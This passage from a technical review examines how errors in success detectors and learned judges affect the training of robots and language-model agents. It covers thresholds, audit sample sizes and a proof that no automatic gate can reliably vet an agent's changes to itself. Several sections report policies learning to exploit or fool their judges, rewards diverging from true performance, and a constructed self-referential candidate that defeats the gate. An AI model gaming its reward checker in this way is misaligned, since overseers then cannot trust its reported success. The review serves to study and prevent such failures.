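An average with an error bar can hide a split between runs that succeed and runs that collapse. Final success rates of 62%, 63%, 64%, 65% and 66% have the same mean as four runs at 80% and one at 0%. A report should therefore give every run's final success rate, along with the total number of runs and how many collapsed, using a definition of collapse chosen before training. The median of the other runs is then meaningful. *Memory or a Clock?* fixed its list of 30 seeds in advance and used the same seeds for both of the systems it compared, which also prevents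 researchers from leaving out a bad run without saying so.

The choice of checkpoint also affects how much runs appear to differ. In the runs with 50% of groups flipped, the best checkpoints averaged 0.599 with a standard deviation of 0.113, while late in training the average was 0.355 and the standard deviation was 0.339. Choosing each run's best checkpoint cut the measured loss from 53.5 points to 30.1 and hid about two-thirds of the spread. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both the best and the final checkpoint, the true reward alongside the training reward, and the detector's error rates on the policy's own attempts at the start and end of training.

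Comparing acceptance rates with true success rates also helps explain why one run falls behind others. If a run's acceptance rate climbs while its true success rate stalls or falls, the policy has probably found a behavior that the detector wrongly accepts. If both rates rise slowly, a weak reward signal is the more likely cause, and longer training may help.

A learned detector also has its own random seed, which affects which cases it misjudges. Training ten policies against one detector shows how often policies exploit that particular detector. To measure how often the whole method fails, researchers would also have to train a new detector for each run.

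## What happens when the detector is made better or worse

Researchers can measure the effect of a better detector by training the same policy twice, changing only the detector, and comparing how often the two agents really succeed. In the few experiments that come close to this design, the better detector usually produced the better agent. The size of the benefit is much harder to predict. One far more accurate checker added less than a point to a language model's score, while a robot with a moderately more accurate reward model succeeded in 50% of trials instead of 10%.

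### A reward based on the steps left

Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, trained robots with a detector that estimates how far away success is. They started from PaLI, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on recorded demonstrations to do two things: copy the demonstrated actions and predict how many time steps remained until the robot reached its goal. Write $d(o_t,g)$ for the predicted number of steps from the camera image $o_t$ to the goal $g$. The reward for an action is the reduction in that number,

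$$r_t = d(o_t,g) - d(o_{t+1},g),$$

and the detector reports success when $d(o_t,g) \le s$, where $s$ is a very small number of steps. If the prediction falls from 40 to 37, the action earns 3. If the robot drops a peg and the prediction jumps from 37 to 60, the action earns −23.

A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model supplied the rewards and success verdicts throughout practice, while REINFORCE updated a separate copy that served as the policy. A success verdict ends the attempt but adds no reward of its own. Ending the attempt keeps the training data from filling up with images of a robot resting beside a finished task. But both signals come from the same prediction, so a failed attempt that looks finished earns reward for apparent progress and ends before the robot can correct it.

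Some errors affect the success detector but not the rewards. If the model overestimates the remaining steps by ten throughout an attempt, the error cancels out of the differences between predictions, so the rewards stay the same. But the prediction never falls to the threshold, so the detector rejects every success. An error that appears only in certain positions, for example when the gripper hides the peg, distorts the rewards as well.

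Predicting the remaining steps also makes better use of data that contain no failed attempts. In a simulated insertion task, every recording ended in success, but the time limit was long enough for the robot to drop the peg and pick it up again. The model can learn from such recordings that a dropped peg means many more steps. In one example, its prediction became much less certain as soon as a socket began to slip from the gripper, although this was barely visible from one wrist camera and invisible from the others. Ghasemipour and colleagues found the threshold much more reliable than a yes-or-no success classifier trained at the same stage. Failures unlike anything in the recordings remain a problem for the method.

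The main experiments used a robot arm that pushes coloured blocks across a table. In simulation, a policy trained to imitate a tenth of the available demonstrations succeeded 45% of the time. Adding 10% more robot time for practice raised this to 75%, whereas using eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60%. On real arms, about 20 hours of practice raised the success rate from 62–63% to 87–88%, with one person looking after three or four robots. The real robots also learned to push a banana, which did not appear in the demonstrations, and about eight hours of practice raised their success rate on this task from 63% to 85%.

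These figures compare practice with imitation rather than comparing detectors, so they show only that the detector was good enough to be useful. The simulated results may not test the success threshold, because Ghasemipour and colleagues describe the threshold as a substitute for a ground-truth detector in settings that lack one, such as real robots. In the insertion task, the cameras could not show whether the peg had reached the end of the socket, so the researchers added a small reward for true success.

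### Swapping only the reward model

In a separate experiment, Ghasemipour and colleagues did compare rewards, to find out how much PaLI's pretraining on paired images and text contributed. They prepared two weaker versions of the model. Uni-PaLI combined a vision model and a language model that had been trained separately, and the other version started from random weights. Policies built from these versions performed so badly that they used a policy built from the full PaLI model in every run and changed only the model that computed the rewards.

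Rewards from full PaLI produced the best agents, followed by those from Uni-PaLI and then those from the randomly initialised model. The differences were large enough that a reward model built from full PaLI with 20% of the demonstrations trained better policies than one built from Uni-PaLI with 80%. Results with the randomly initialised model's rewards varied widely between seeds, and with 10% or 20% of the demonstrations those rewards hardly improved the policy.

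This design changes only the reward model, but it doesn't show which property made one model better than the other. Pretraining on paired images and text could have made the predictions more accurate on average, steadier from one image to the next, or more reliable in unfamiliar scenes. Another result gives some support to the last possibility. When the models learned from real-world demonstrations and the robot then practised in simulation, full PaLI's rewards raised success from 22% to 59%, while Uni-PaLI's rewards worked much more slowly.

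With full PaLI, repeated runs gave similar results. The researchers ran each simulated setting with three seeds. On real robots, they ran the experiment with 20% of the demonstrations twice, once with three robots and once with four. Three runs would still often miss an occasional collapse. The researchers stopped simulated training when success levelled off, and they observed that training past the peak can lower the success rate, which they suspect happens because the policy over-optimises the reward. A team without an independent measure of success would have trouble telling when to stop.

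An older study varied the size of the detector. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, used CLIP, a type of model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. Their reward model compared the current image $o$ with the goal $l$ and with other possible goals $l'$, and turned the similarity scores into a probability:

$$p(o,l) = \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(o,l)/\tau)}{\sum_{l'}\exp(\text{sim}(o,l')/\tau)}.$$

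Here $\tau$ controls how sharply the probability favours the best match. The agent received a reward of 1 if $p$ exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

In a simulated household, agents learned to find, lift and place objects using only rewards from CLIP models. These models ranged from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and the larger ones had a better trade-off between precision and true positive rate on a fixed set of recordings. Agents trained with the larger models also earned more true reward on new tasks. The models differed in the design of their image networks too, so the improvement may not be due to size alone. Measured and true reward rose together, with a persistent gap between them, and no exploitation appeared within the training budget.

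Baumli and colleagues also tested a much smaller change, which was to reword the goal. Their agent had to open apps on a simulated Android phone by tapping and swiping. Agents did better when the reward model compared the screen with a description such as "Screenshot of [app] on Android" than with the command "Open [app]", probably because CLIP learned from image captions, which describe what is visible. The network stayed the same, so the result can't be due to size or architecture. But the new wording may have both made the scores more accurate and shifted them relative to the threshold.

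### Three rewards for a real robot

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) first used simulated manipulation tasks to study what kind of reward a learned model should give. They fine-tuned a vision-language model to predict one of three rewards: success or failure, a continuous measure of progress, or a progress score from 1 to 5. Both progress rewards trained the policy almost as well as the simulator's true success labels, but the learned success-or-failure reward did significantly worse.

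The true verdicts in this comparison were also pass or fail, so the learned pass-or-fail rewards must have performed worse because of their errors, not their format. A graded score may make errors less harmful, because scoring a near miss as 5 instead of 4 inflates its reward only slightly, while calling it a success gives it full credit.

The researchers then trained policies with versions of the 1-to-5 reward model from different stages of its training, and with the original model before fine-tuning. Across three tasks, the reward model's accuracy on held-out recordings correlated with the policy's success at 0.83, which accounts for about 69% of the variation in success. This correlation probably overstates how well accuracy would predict success across unrelated detectors, because most of these reward models were versions of one network. Further training is likely to reduce every kind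 of error that network makes, while detectors from different developers can have similar accuracy but very different weaknesses.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,831 recordings of real robots, each with a human-checked score from 1 to 5, and tested 22 models on it. They measured mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and correct scores. Their own RoboReward 8B had the lowest error, 0.665, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.691. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, came eleventh at 0.906. The other models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

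RoboReward's training data includes artificial failures made from recordings of successes. These either pair a video with an instruction that the robot had not carried out or cut the video off before the robot finished. Without these examples, the error of a smaller version with 4 billion parameters rose from 0.845 to 1.450. But on the part of the benchmark made up of real policies' successes and failures, the artificial failures made no clear difference to the error (0.806 with them and 0.797 without). The overall gain may therefore come largely from test recordings with the same kinds of artificial failure.

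The real-robot experiment tests most directly how much a better reward model helps. A robot arm practised two tasks that neither reward model had trained on: moving a toy monkey onto a towel and opening a drawer. The researchers trained the same starting policy with the same method using three different sources of reward, then tested each resulting policy 20 times.

| Source of reward | Benchmark error | Monkey onto towel | Drawer open |
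|---|---|---|---|
| (Before practice) | – | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 50% | 80% |
| Human | – | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward produced 64% of the improvement that human rewards did on the monkey task and 88% on the drawer task, compared with 7% and 44% for Gemini. With 20 trials per policy, the difference between the two models is unlikely to be due to chance on the monkey task (p = 0.01 by Fisher's exact test) and borderline on the drawer task (p = 0.05). The differences between RoboReward and human rewards could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19 and 0.66). These tests account only for chance variation between trials, not for how much the policies would vary if the training were repeated.

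Both comparisons change more than accuracy. The two models gave scores on the same scale, but they had different training data and probably made different kinds of mistakes. The human gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 for anything else, so replacing the human with RoboReward changed both the judge and the type of reward.

The average benchmark error may also be a poor predictor of error on these two tasks. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had an error of 0.395 on recordings from one source and 1.394 on those from another. RoboReward 8B, the best model overall, had an error of 1.394 on recordings of one two-armed robot. Two models whose average errors differ by 0.24 could therefore differ by much more, or not at all, on a particular task.

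### Improvement without a comparison

Many self-improving agents train with only one detector. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Gemini-based agent that plays 3D video games from screen images, using a keyboard and mouse. When the agent learns in a new game, a second model proposes tasks and a third scores its attempts. The agent learned new skills this way in environments it had not trained in, including worlds generated by another model, Genie 3.

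Such a result shows that the whole system can improve, but not how much of the improvement depends on the reward model's accuracy. Well-chosen tasks and extra experience in the new game may have contributed. A run with random scores, like those in the language-model experiments, would help separate these causes, and a run with human scores would show how much the reward model's errors limit the improvement. In the monkey experiment, the rise from 5% to 50% would look like a complete success without the human-reward run, which reached 75%.

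The same limit applies to studies of computer-use agents. *DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) trained an agent to operate Android phones, and *WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained agents to use websites. Both used learned models to judge success. The agents improved, so the evaluators provided a useful signal, but results from a single evaluator can't show what a better one would have added. The comparison of goal wordings by Baumli and colleagues comes closer to showing this, although its task, opening an app, is very simple.

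### Two judges for the same programming problems

Plesner and colleagues, who ran the earlier experiments with flipped test results, also replaced the tests with a language model judge. The judge received a program and its unit tests and predicted, without running anything, which tests the program would pass. The policy was always Qwen3 8B, and the judge was a Qwen3 model with either 4 billion or 30 billion parameters. The researchers ran the real tests to measure true performance. The table gives the average score on new problems, where 1 means passing every test.

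| Source of reward | Best score | Final score | Step of best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 0.487 | 0.487 | – |
| 4B judge | 0.704 | 0.652 | 39 |
| 30B judge | 0.871 | 0.869 | 179 |
| Real tests | 0.900 | 0.884 | 209 |

Training with the larger judge produced 93% of the improvement that training with the real tests did, and training with the smaller judge produced 53%, comparing the best scores from each. Comparing final scores instead lowers the smaller judge's figure to 42%, because the policy trained with it peaked early and then got worse. Each judge was used in only one run, while the figures for the real tests are averages of four. The difference between the judges is far larger than the usual variation between seeds with real tests, but in a repeat run with the smaller judge, the policy might peak at a different step or decline less.

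The smaller judge's scores kept rising while the policy's true performance fell. This would happen if the policy had learned to exploit the judge, but the judge scored training problems and the real tests scored new ones. So Plesner and colleagues don't claim to have identified an exploit.

Replacing one judge with the other changed both how often the judge was wrong and which programs it got wrong. Both judges had a TPR above 90% on the programs they judged, but the smaller judge had lower precision. Each judge saw programs from a different policy, however, and precision depends on how often the policy succeeds. A judge with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.30 would have a precision of 95% if the policy were right 85% of the time, and 85% if it were right 65% of the time. Some of the measured difference in precision could therefore be a result of the worse policy, so the difference is not enough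 to conclude that false positives caused the damage. Having both judges score the same set of programs would show how much of the difference comes from the judges themselves.

### Why accuracy predicts gains only roughly

Studies of answer checkers suggest that large differences in accuracy affect whether training helps. *VerifyBench* (Yan and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models check an answer against a reference answer. Gupta and Joshi report that in its training experiments, checkers with 81% accuracy or less left the policy worse than it started, while those with 92% or more improved it.

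Random errors can't easily explain the harm. If right and wrong answers were equally common in the test, 81% accuracy would correspond to a J of 0.62, and policies in the flipped-verdict experiments improved even when J was much lower. The less accurate judges probably made systematic errors that the policy learned to repeat, or did much worse on the policy's answers than on the test. *VerifyBench* also found that smaller models had particular difficulty, so the less accurate judges may also have been smaller than the others.

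A large difference in accuracy can also have almost no effect. xVerify, a language model that checks answers, is far more accurate than the rule-based checker Math-Verify, but Gupta and Joshi report that using it for rewards improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. Part of the reason may be that policies learn to avoid false negatives, as they did when a checker rejected English. Gupta and Joshi also mention policies that learned to put their final answers in a LaTeX box, which Math-Verify recognises. Once a policy boxes every answer, the more accurate checker has few errors left to correct.

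Some errors in a score don't affect training. Suppose four attempts deserve progress scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. One reward model gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, so its mean absolute error is 1, but subtracting the average score removes this error. Another model gives them 1, 2, 4 and 3. Its mean absolute error is only 0.5, but it trains the policy to prefer the third attempt to the fourth, which was better.

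A detector must also give different scores to the attempts the policy makes. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make learning extremely slow if its scores barely vary across the policy's answers. A less accurate model whose scores vary more can then train a better policy. Accuracy in their paper measures whether the model ranks pairs of answers correctly, not how far apart their scores are.

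A short calculation shows why the variation matters. Write $r$ for the score of an attempt, $\bar r$ for the average score and $g$ for the change to the policy that would make the attempt more likely. REINFORCE with the average as its baseline changes the policy in the direction $\mathbb{E}[(r-\bar r)g]$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the length of this average push:

$$\big\|\mathbb{E}[(r-\bar r)\,g]\big\| \le \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(r)}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|g\|^2}.$$

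A detector whose scores hardly vary pushes the agent only weakly toward success, even if it ranks every success above every failure. For example, a reward model that gives every success 0.51 and every failure 0.50 produces an average push only 1% as strong as a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. A pass-or-fail detector with random errors, a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 retains 80% of the strength.

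GRPO largely removes this disadvantage because it divides by the standard deviation, but it can't learn from a group in which all the scores are equal. If a policy succeeds in 1% of its attempts, a perfect pass-or-fail detector rejects all eight attempts in 92% of groups. A reward model that gives credit for partial progress could distinguish between attempts in many of those groups, even if it sometimes misjudged the final outcome. If a policy succeeds half the time, the perfect detector would give all eight attempts the same score in fewer than 1% of groups, and it would probably be the better choice. The best detector therefore depends partly on the policy, as Razin and colleagues also conclude.

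More variation in the scores doesn't always help, because random false positives can increase the variance while weakening the signal. The inequality therefore limits how strongly the scores can push the policy, but doesn't guarantee that the policy learns anything useful.

Average accuracy also doesn't measure how easily the policy can find the detector's mistakes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, judges that write out their verdicts were fooled by simple patterns in up to 77.9% of cases, while judges that only output a score resisted them. When the researchers trained policies with a fine-tuned judge of the first kind, its rewards diverged from true performance at around step 450. A rule checker that wrongly rejected many answers lowered the policy's final performance but caused no such divergence. In another study, policies trained with a judge that worked through a checklist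 did better than those trained with specialised reward models, although the judge was less accurate on a standard benchmark. The checklist also divided one overall judgment into several smaller ones, and this change in the form of the reward may explain the benefit.

A comparison of detectors is only as reliable as its measure of true success. In creative writing, where no program can check the result, researchers may use a stronger language model as the final judge. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which policies exploited ordinary judges of every size. The researchers then tried judges that reason before giving a verdict. Policies trained with these judges also scored well with the final judge, and beat their opponents in 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. But their answers had also fooled the final judge, so part of the better detector's apparent benefit was measurement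 error.

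## How accurate a detector has to be

In the *VerifyBench* experiments, checkers that were at least 92% accurate improved the policy. That figure doesn't apply everywhere, because the accuracy a detector needs depends on how often the policy succeeds, how training uses the detector's verdicts, how many attempts the team can run, and whether the policy can learn to trigger the detector's errors.

### Why hard tasks demand the most

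Suppose a team wants 95% of the attempts it imitates to be real successes. Rearranging the precision formula gives the highest FPR that achieves a precision of $P$ at a success rate of $s$:

$$\text{FPR}_{\max} = \text{TPR}\cdot\frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{1-P}{P}.$$

With a TPR of 0.9 and a success rate of 10%, the limit on the false positive rate is 0.9 × 1/9 × 1/19, or about 0.5%. In 1,000 attempts, such a detector accepts 90 of the 100 successes and can accept at most 4 of the 900 failures. If half of all attempts succeed, the limit rises to about 4.7%.

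| Success rate | Highest FPR for 80% precision | Highest FPR for 95% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.23% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 0.53% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 4.7% |
| 80% | 90% | 18.9% |

A detector with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05 classifies 95% of attempts correctly at any success rate, but its precision falls from 95% when half of the attempts succeed to 68% when a tenth do and 16% when one in a hundred does. A hard task therefore needs the most accurate detector in early rounds, when the team has the fewest real successes to train it on. The required accuracy falls as the policy improves, but the detector may also become less accurate because more of the failures are near misses.

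The 95% precision target is a choice. In the programming experiments of Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, a training set in which half the programs were wrong still produced about half of the full gain. At a success rate of 10%, a precision of 50% allows a false positive rate of 10%, about 19 times the limit for 95% precision.

When errors are random, how accurate a detector has to be for reinforcement learning depends mostly on how many attempts the agent can make. If half of the attempts succeed and the detector flips verdicts at random, an agent whose detector has a J of 0.5 needs four times as many attempts as one with a perfect detector to get the same signal-to-noise ratio. That may be practical for short programs, but a robot that needs 10 hours of practice with a perfect detector would need 40.

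No average error rate is low enough to guarantee safety if the policy can exploit the errors. A trick that first appears in one attempt in 23,000 adds almost nothing to the false positive rate, but it can still become the policy's main behavior once the policy finds it.

### Choosing a threshold

Many detectors score each attempt and accept it if the score is above a threshold the designer chooses. A stricter threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. The ROC curve shows this tradeoff by plotting the true positive rate (TPR) against the false positive rate (FPR) at every threshold.

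The table shows four thresholds for an invented detector. The last two columns assume a policy that succeeds 10% of the time.

| Threshold | TPR | FPR | J | Precision | Attempts per acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 35% | 3.6 |
| Middle | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 67% | 7.4 |
| Strict | 0.60 | 0.005 | 0.595 | 93% | 16 |
| Very strict | 0.12 | 0.001 | 0.119 | 93% | 78 |

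Moving from the strict to the very strict threshold cuts accepted attempts to a fifth without raising precision, because the true-positive and false-positive rates fall by the same factor and their ratio stays at 120. If the curve continues in a straight line to zero, no threshold can give this detector 95% precision on this task.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved the general form of this limit for language models that produce many answers and use a detector to choose one. If a model keeps answering until the detector accepts, its accuracy equals the detector's precision. Write $T'(0)$ for the slope of the ROC curve where the FPR reaches zero. As the threshold rises, accuracy approaches

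$$\frac{T'(0)\,s}{T'(0)\,s + 1 - s}.$$

Reaching 95% accuracy requires a slope of 171 when the success rate is 10% and 19 when it is 50%. The exception is a detector that scores some real successes above every failure, because a high enough threshold then removes all false positives and accuracy reaches 100%.

Choosing the highest-scoring of $N$ answers leads to the same limit as $N$ grows. With only two answers, accuracy depends on the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random success scores higher than a random failure:

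$$\text{accuracy} = s^2 + 2s(1-s)\,\text{AUC}.$$

The invented detector has an AUC of about 0.97, so using it to choose the better of two answers raises accuracy from 10% to about 18%. Another detector could have the same AUC but an ROC curve with a slope of only 20 near a false positive rate of zero. It would work equally well for choosing between two answers, but with unlimited answers, accuracy would level off at 69% instead of 93%. AUC, a common summary of detector quality, barely measures the part of the curve that matters for strict selection.

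Testing a detector on a few answers can't guarantee how well it will select from many. Dorner and colleagues prove that any results up to a fixed sampling budget are compatible with a final accuracy of 0% or 100%. Even if the ROC curve always bends downwards, as it usually should, the same early results can precede either perfect accuracy or no further gain. In their experiments on school mathematics, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B were equally good judges when choosing among few answers, but a gap appeared with more.

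Predicting accuracy may be easier in practice than the proof suggests. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) modelled the verifier's errors and used a pilot of 32 samples to predict accuracy for up to 8,192. With a simulated verifier, its predictions were off by 1.9 percentage points on average, compared with 7.6 for a simple power law. On real software bugs, however, the power law predicted accuracy better when the system chose the highest-scoring patch. Real detectors seem to be more regular than the worst cases in the proof, but a team still needs evidence that this is true of its own detector.

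### When more tries make things worse

False positives do more harm when a system keeps trying until something passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had language models write at least 200 programs for each HumanEval problem. They accepted programs that passed the original unit tests, and used a much larger set of tests to check which were correct. Weaker models had a higher share of false positives among their accepted programs. Some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made.

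The researchers then scored a correct program as 1, a wrong program that passed as a penalty, and no passing program as 0. Even with free computation, the best number of attempts was often below 10. Easy problems tend to yield a passing program within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. If the penalty for a wrong program is larger than the value of a correct one, the best number of attempts for a weak model can be zero.

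A system that collects training data in this way has the same problem. Suppose it takes one accepted attempt for each task, using a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. On a task the policy solves half the time, the accepted attempt is 99% likely to be correct. On a task it solves once in a thousand attempts, the probability is 8%. Hard tasks like the second contribute as many examples per task as easy ones, and most of those examples are wrong.

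### What carries over to training

Unlike choosing among a policy's answers, training changes the policy itself. Dorner and colleagues connect the two through reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. As the penalty's weight shrinks to zero, the best policy under the detector's rewards becomes the starting policy restricted to the attempts that the detector accepts. Its success rate then equals the detector's precision on the starting policy's attempts. They suggest that the ROC curve near zero false positives might therefore also limit training.

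This result assumes the blind-spot case described earlier, in which the detector always gives the same verdict on the same attempt, so an accepted failure keeps earning the full reward. Random errors that change each time don't impose this limit, as El Mansouri and colleagues showed in a model with a light penalty.

Training can also end below the limit if one accepted failure is easier to learn than the real task, as when models learned to write "python". It can end above the limit if the accepted failures have nothing in common, as with the leaky programming tests, because learning to solve one problem then helps with the others. The ROC limit is therefore useful as a warning about persistent errors, but it doesn't reliably predict how a particular run will end.

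### Precision or J

Gupta and Joshi found conflicting advice about which measure to optimise. They report that Plesner and colleagues recommend favouring precision, while Rad and colleagues recommend maximising J rather than precision alone. The choice can change which threshold to use. For the invented detector, J is highest at the middle threshold, but precision is much higher at the strict one.

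In the current version of their paper, Plesner and colleagues state that their data establish neither an accuracy threshold nor a general preference between precision and the true-positive rate. Their experiment with unequal error rates could not have settled the question because of how it added errors. For each group of attempts at a problem, the software decided at random whether to reject all the successes, and separately whether to accept all the failures. If it did both, every advantage changed sign, and if it did only one, all the scores were equal and the group had no effect.

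With a false-negative rate of 30% and a false-positive rate of 10%, 63% of groups keep their correct advantages, 3% have them reversed and 34% have no effect. Swapping the two rates gives the same percentages, apart from complications caused by a penalty for badly formatted answers, so the experiment can't show which kind of error is worse.

The better measure probably depends on how training uses the verdicts. Filtered imitation copies whatever the detector accepts, so precision matters most, provided the team can run enough attempts to fill the training set. For reinforcement learning, in the GRPO model of Rad and colleagues, the strength of the training signal depends on the advantage gap $J/\tilde\sigma$ described earlier, rather than on $J$ alone. The table gives this gap for the invented detector.

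| Success rate | Middle threshold (J = 0.85) | Strict threshold (J = 0.595) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.3 |

The strict threshold gives the stronger signal when successes are rare, even though its J is lower, but the middle threshold is better once half of the attempts succeed. A designer could therefore start with the strict threshold and relax it as the policy improves. The calculation assumes random errors and large groups, and no experiment covered here tests such a schedule. Exploitable errors are another reason for caution, because a lower threshold may accept a trick that the strict one rejected.

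A detector with low precision can still be useful if its verdict is only one piece of evidence. Gupta and Joshi describe a majority-voting study in which a tool-based verifier gave some answers more weight. Only 25–39% of the answers it approved were correct. Training on the weighted vote still produced better policies than training on an ordinary vote in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding the answers the verifier rejected, however, made results worse.

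### Detectors that only end a subtask

Some robots use a success detector to decide when to move on to the next step, but don't train on its verdicts. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) studies robots in which a vision-language model plans the task and issues short instructions, and a second model turns each instruction into movements. The paper compares three rules for returning control to the planner: a success detector, a fixed timer, and the planner's estimate of how long the instruction would take.

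The success detector performed consistently well. It still helped with moderate error, but large errors significantly reduced performance. This detector was also a vision-language model, but it had access to the simulator's internal state, so its original accuracy was higher than can be expected on a real robot.

Errors probably do less harm here because the planner can correct them. After a false positive, it looks at the scene again and can repeat the instruction. After a false negative, the robot loses time. The timer results support this explanation. Returning control to the planner every 4 to 8 seconds reduced performance only slightly, even though a timer carries no information about success.

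The harm would be greater if nothing checked the scene after the verdict, as with the faulty verifier in Wang, Li and colleagues' experiment.

### A classifier that was good enough

Success classifiers that are generally more than 95% accurate can be enough to train real robots. Luo, Xu and colleagues used such classifiers to train policies that succeeded in every test trial on tasks that included inserting a computer drive, assembling furniture and fitting a timing belt. Most tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training. Policies trained only to imitate people had an average success rate of about 50%.

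The team cropped the camera images to the relevant area and could collect more examples of cases where a classifier gave false positives or false negatives. These targeted examples matter more than overall accuracy because they remove errors that the policy would otherwise encounter repeatedly.

Other parts of the system probably also made the errors less harmful. Half of each training batch came from stored human demonstrations and corrections, and the person correcting the robot could have noticed if it began to exploit the classifier. The results therefore don't show that 95% accuracy would be enough for a robot practising alone.

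The accuracy figure also applies to single images, and an attempt contains many. If one accepted image is enough to count an attempt as a success, a classifier that wrongly accepts 0.1% of images would accept 9.5% of failed attempts lasting 100 images, assuming independent errors. Errors on neighbouring images usually occur together, which makes the rate lower than 9.5%, but a team should still measure error rates on whole attempts.

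### Auditing a detector

An audit of a detector should use attempts by the policy being trained, not demonstrations or an old test set. People label the attempts without seeing the detector's verdicts, then compare their labels with the verdicts. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false positives and false negatives separately, and trying to fool detectors that are models.

A random sample of attempts may contain too few failures to measure the detector's FPR accurately. If a policy succeeds 90% of the time, 300 random attempts contain only about 30 failures. Even if the detector rejects all 30, its FPR could still be as high as 9.5% at the 95% confidence level. The team has to keep labelling until it has enough real failures. It can't take them only from the attempts the detector rejected, because false positives are failures the detector accepted.

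If the detector accepts none of 300 failures, its FPR is below about 1% with 95% confidence. A detector with a 1% FPR would reject all 300 only about 5% of the time, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$. One false acceptance among the 300 raises this bound to about 1.6%.

The same calculation gives the number of failed attempts an audit needs to confirm 95% precision at a TPR of 0.9, assuming the detector accepts none of them. The audit needs 62 if the policy succeeds half the time, 568 if it succeeds 10% of the time, and about 6,260 if it succeeds 1% of the time. A good detector can also fail the audit by chance. One with an FPR of 0.5% would accept none of 300 failed attempts only 22% of the time.

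A team that only wants to filter data for imitation needs only to label a random sample of accepted attempts, which measures precision directly. If it labels 59 and all are real successes, precision is above 95% with 95% confidence, whatever the policy's success rate. The result applies only to that policy, however, so the team would need to repeat the test as training changes the policy.

The true-positive rate (TPR) usually needs less exact measurement. If the detector accepts 90 of 100 real successes, its TPR is probably between 0.83 and 0.94, and any value in that range is accurate enough for most purposes.

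Human labeling errors limit how accurately an audit can measure a detector's errors. If half of the attempts succeed and people mislabel 1% of the successes as failures, a perfect detector would appear to have an FPR of about 1%. Auditors therefore need to recheck every attempt where the detector and the human label disagree.

Random sampling can also easily miss rare tricks. If a trick accounts for one in a thousand failures, a sample of 300 failures will miss it 74% of the time. The team can search for tricks directly and repeat the audit during training, since training should make a successful trick common enough to find.

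### Why no automatic gate can be perfect

A self-improving agent may also propose changes to its own code or weights, with an automatic gate deciding whether to adopt the new version. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that, in general, no gate can meet all three requirements for full reliability: always reaching a decision, approving every real improvement, and approving nothing else.

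For any given gate, the proof constructs a candidate that the gate misclassifies. Suppose an agent is good if it outputs 1 on a certain test, and the current agent outputs 0. The candidate first runs the gate on itself, then outputs 0 if the gate approves and 1 if it rejects. The gate therefore either approves a candidate that is no improvement or rejects one that is. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

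Letting the gate make random choices doesn't help. If a gate that flips coins were right at least two-thirds of the time on every candidate, a program without randomness could work through all the possible coin flips and take the more likely verdict. That program would be a perfect gate, which the proof shows is impossible. Moser and colleagues also show that the problem remains even if the gate only has to find one improvement among the agent's proposals.

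The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary update would fool a gate. It also doesn't rule out very accurate success detectors, because a recording of a finished peg insertion can't run the detector and change its own outcome in response.

A gate can still avoid one kind of error entirely. For example, it can approve only the changes it can prove are improvements, though it will miss others. If the length of each test and the number of proposals are limited, the gate can run every test and make perfect decisions, but only about the score on those limited tests. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which that score rises at every step while the agent's true performance falls.

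## Ways to reduce detector errors and their damage

A team can make a detector err less often by raising its threshold, adding a second check or retraining it. The team can also keep the detector as it is and change how training uses its verdicts. Researchers have tested most of these methods against only one kind of error, and a method that reduces one kind can increase another. For example, rechecking rejected answers recovers correct ones but also lets more wrong ones through.

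### Accepting fewer attempts

*VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a strict threshold while training a robot arm on five tasks, including stacking blocks, scooping snacks into a bowl and drawing a circle. In each of two rounds, the arm made 50 real attempts at each task, and the researchers recorded which ones succeeded. They trained a video model on these attempts and used it to generate 500 imagined attempts per task. A vision-language model with 4 billion parameters judged each imagined attempt from 16 frames. The policy then learned to copy the accepted attempts along with the real successes.

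The detector was too lenient when it simply answered yes or no. The table compares its answers with human labels on 40 attempts.

| | Detector accepts | Detector rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt succeeded | 15 | 7 |
| Attempt failed | 8 | 10 |

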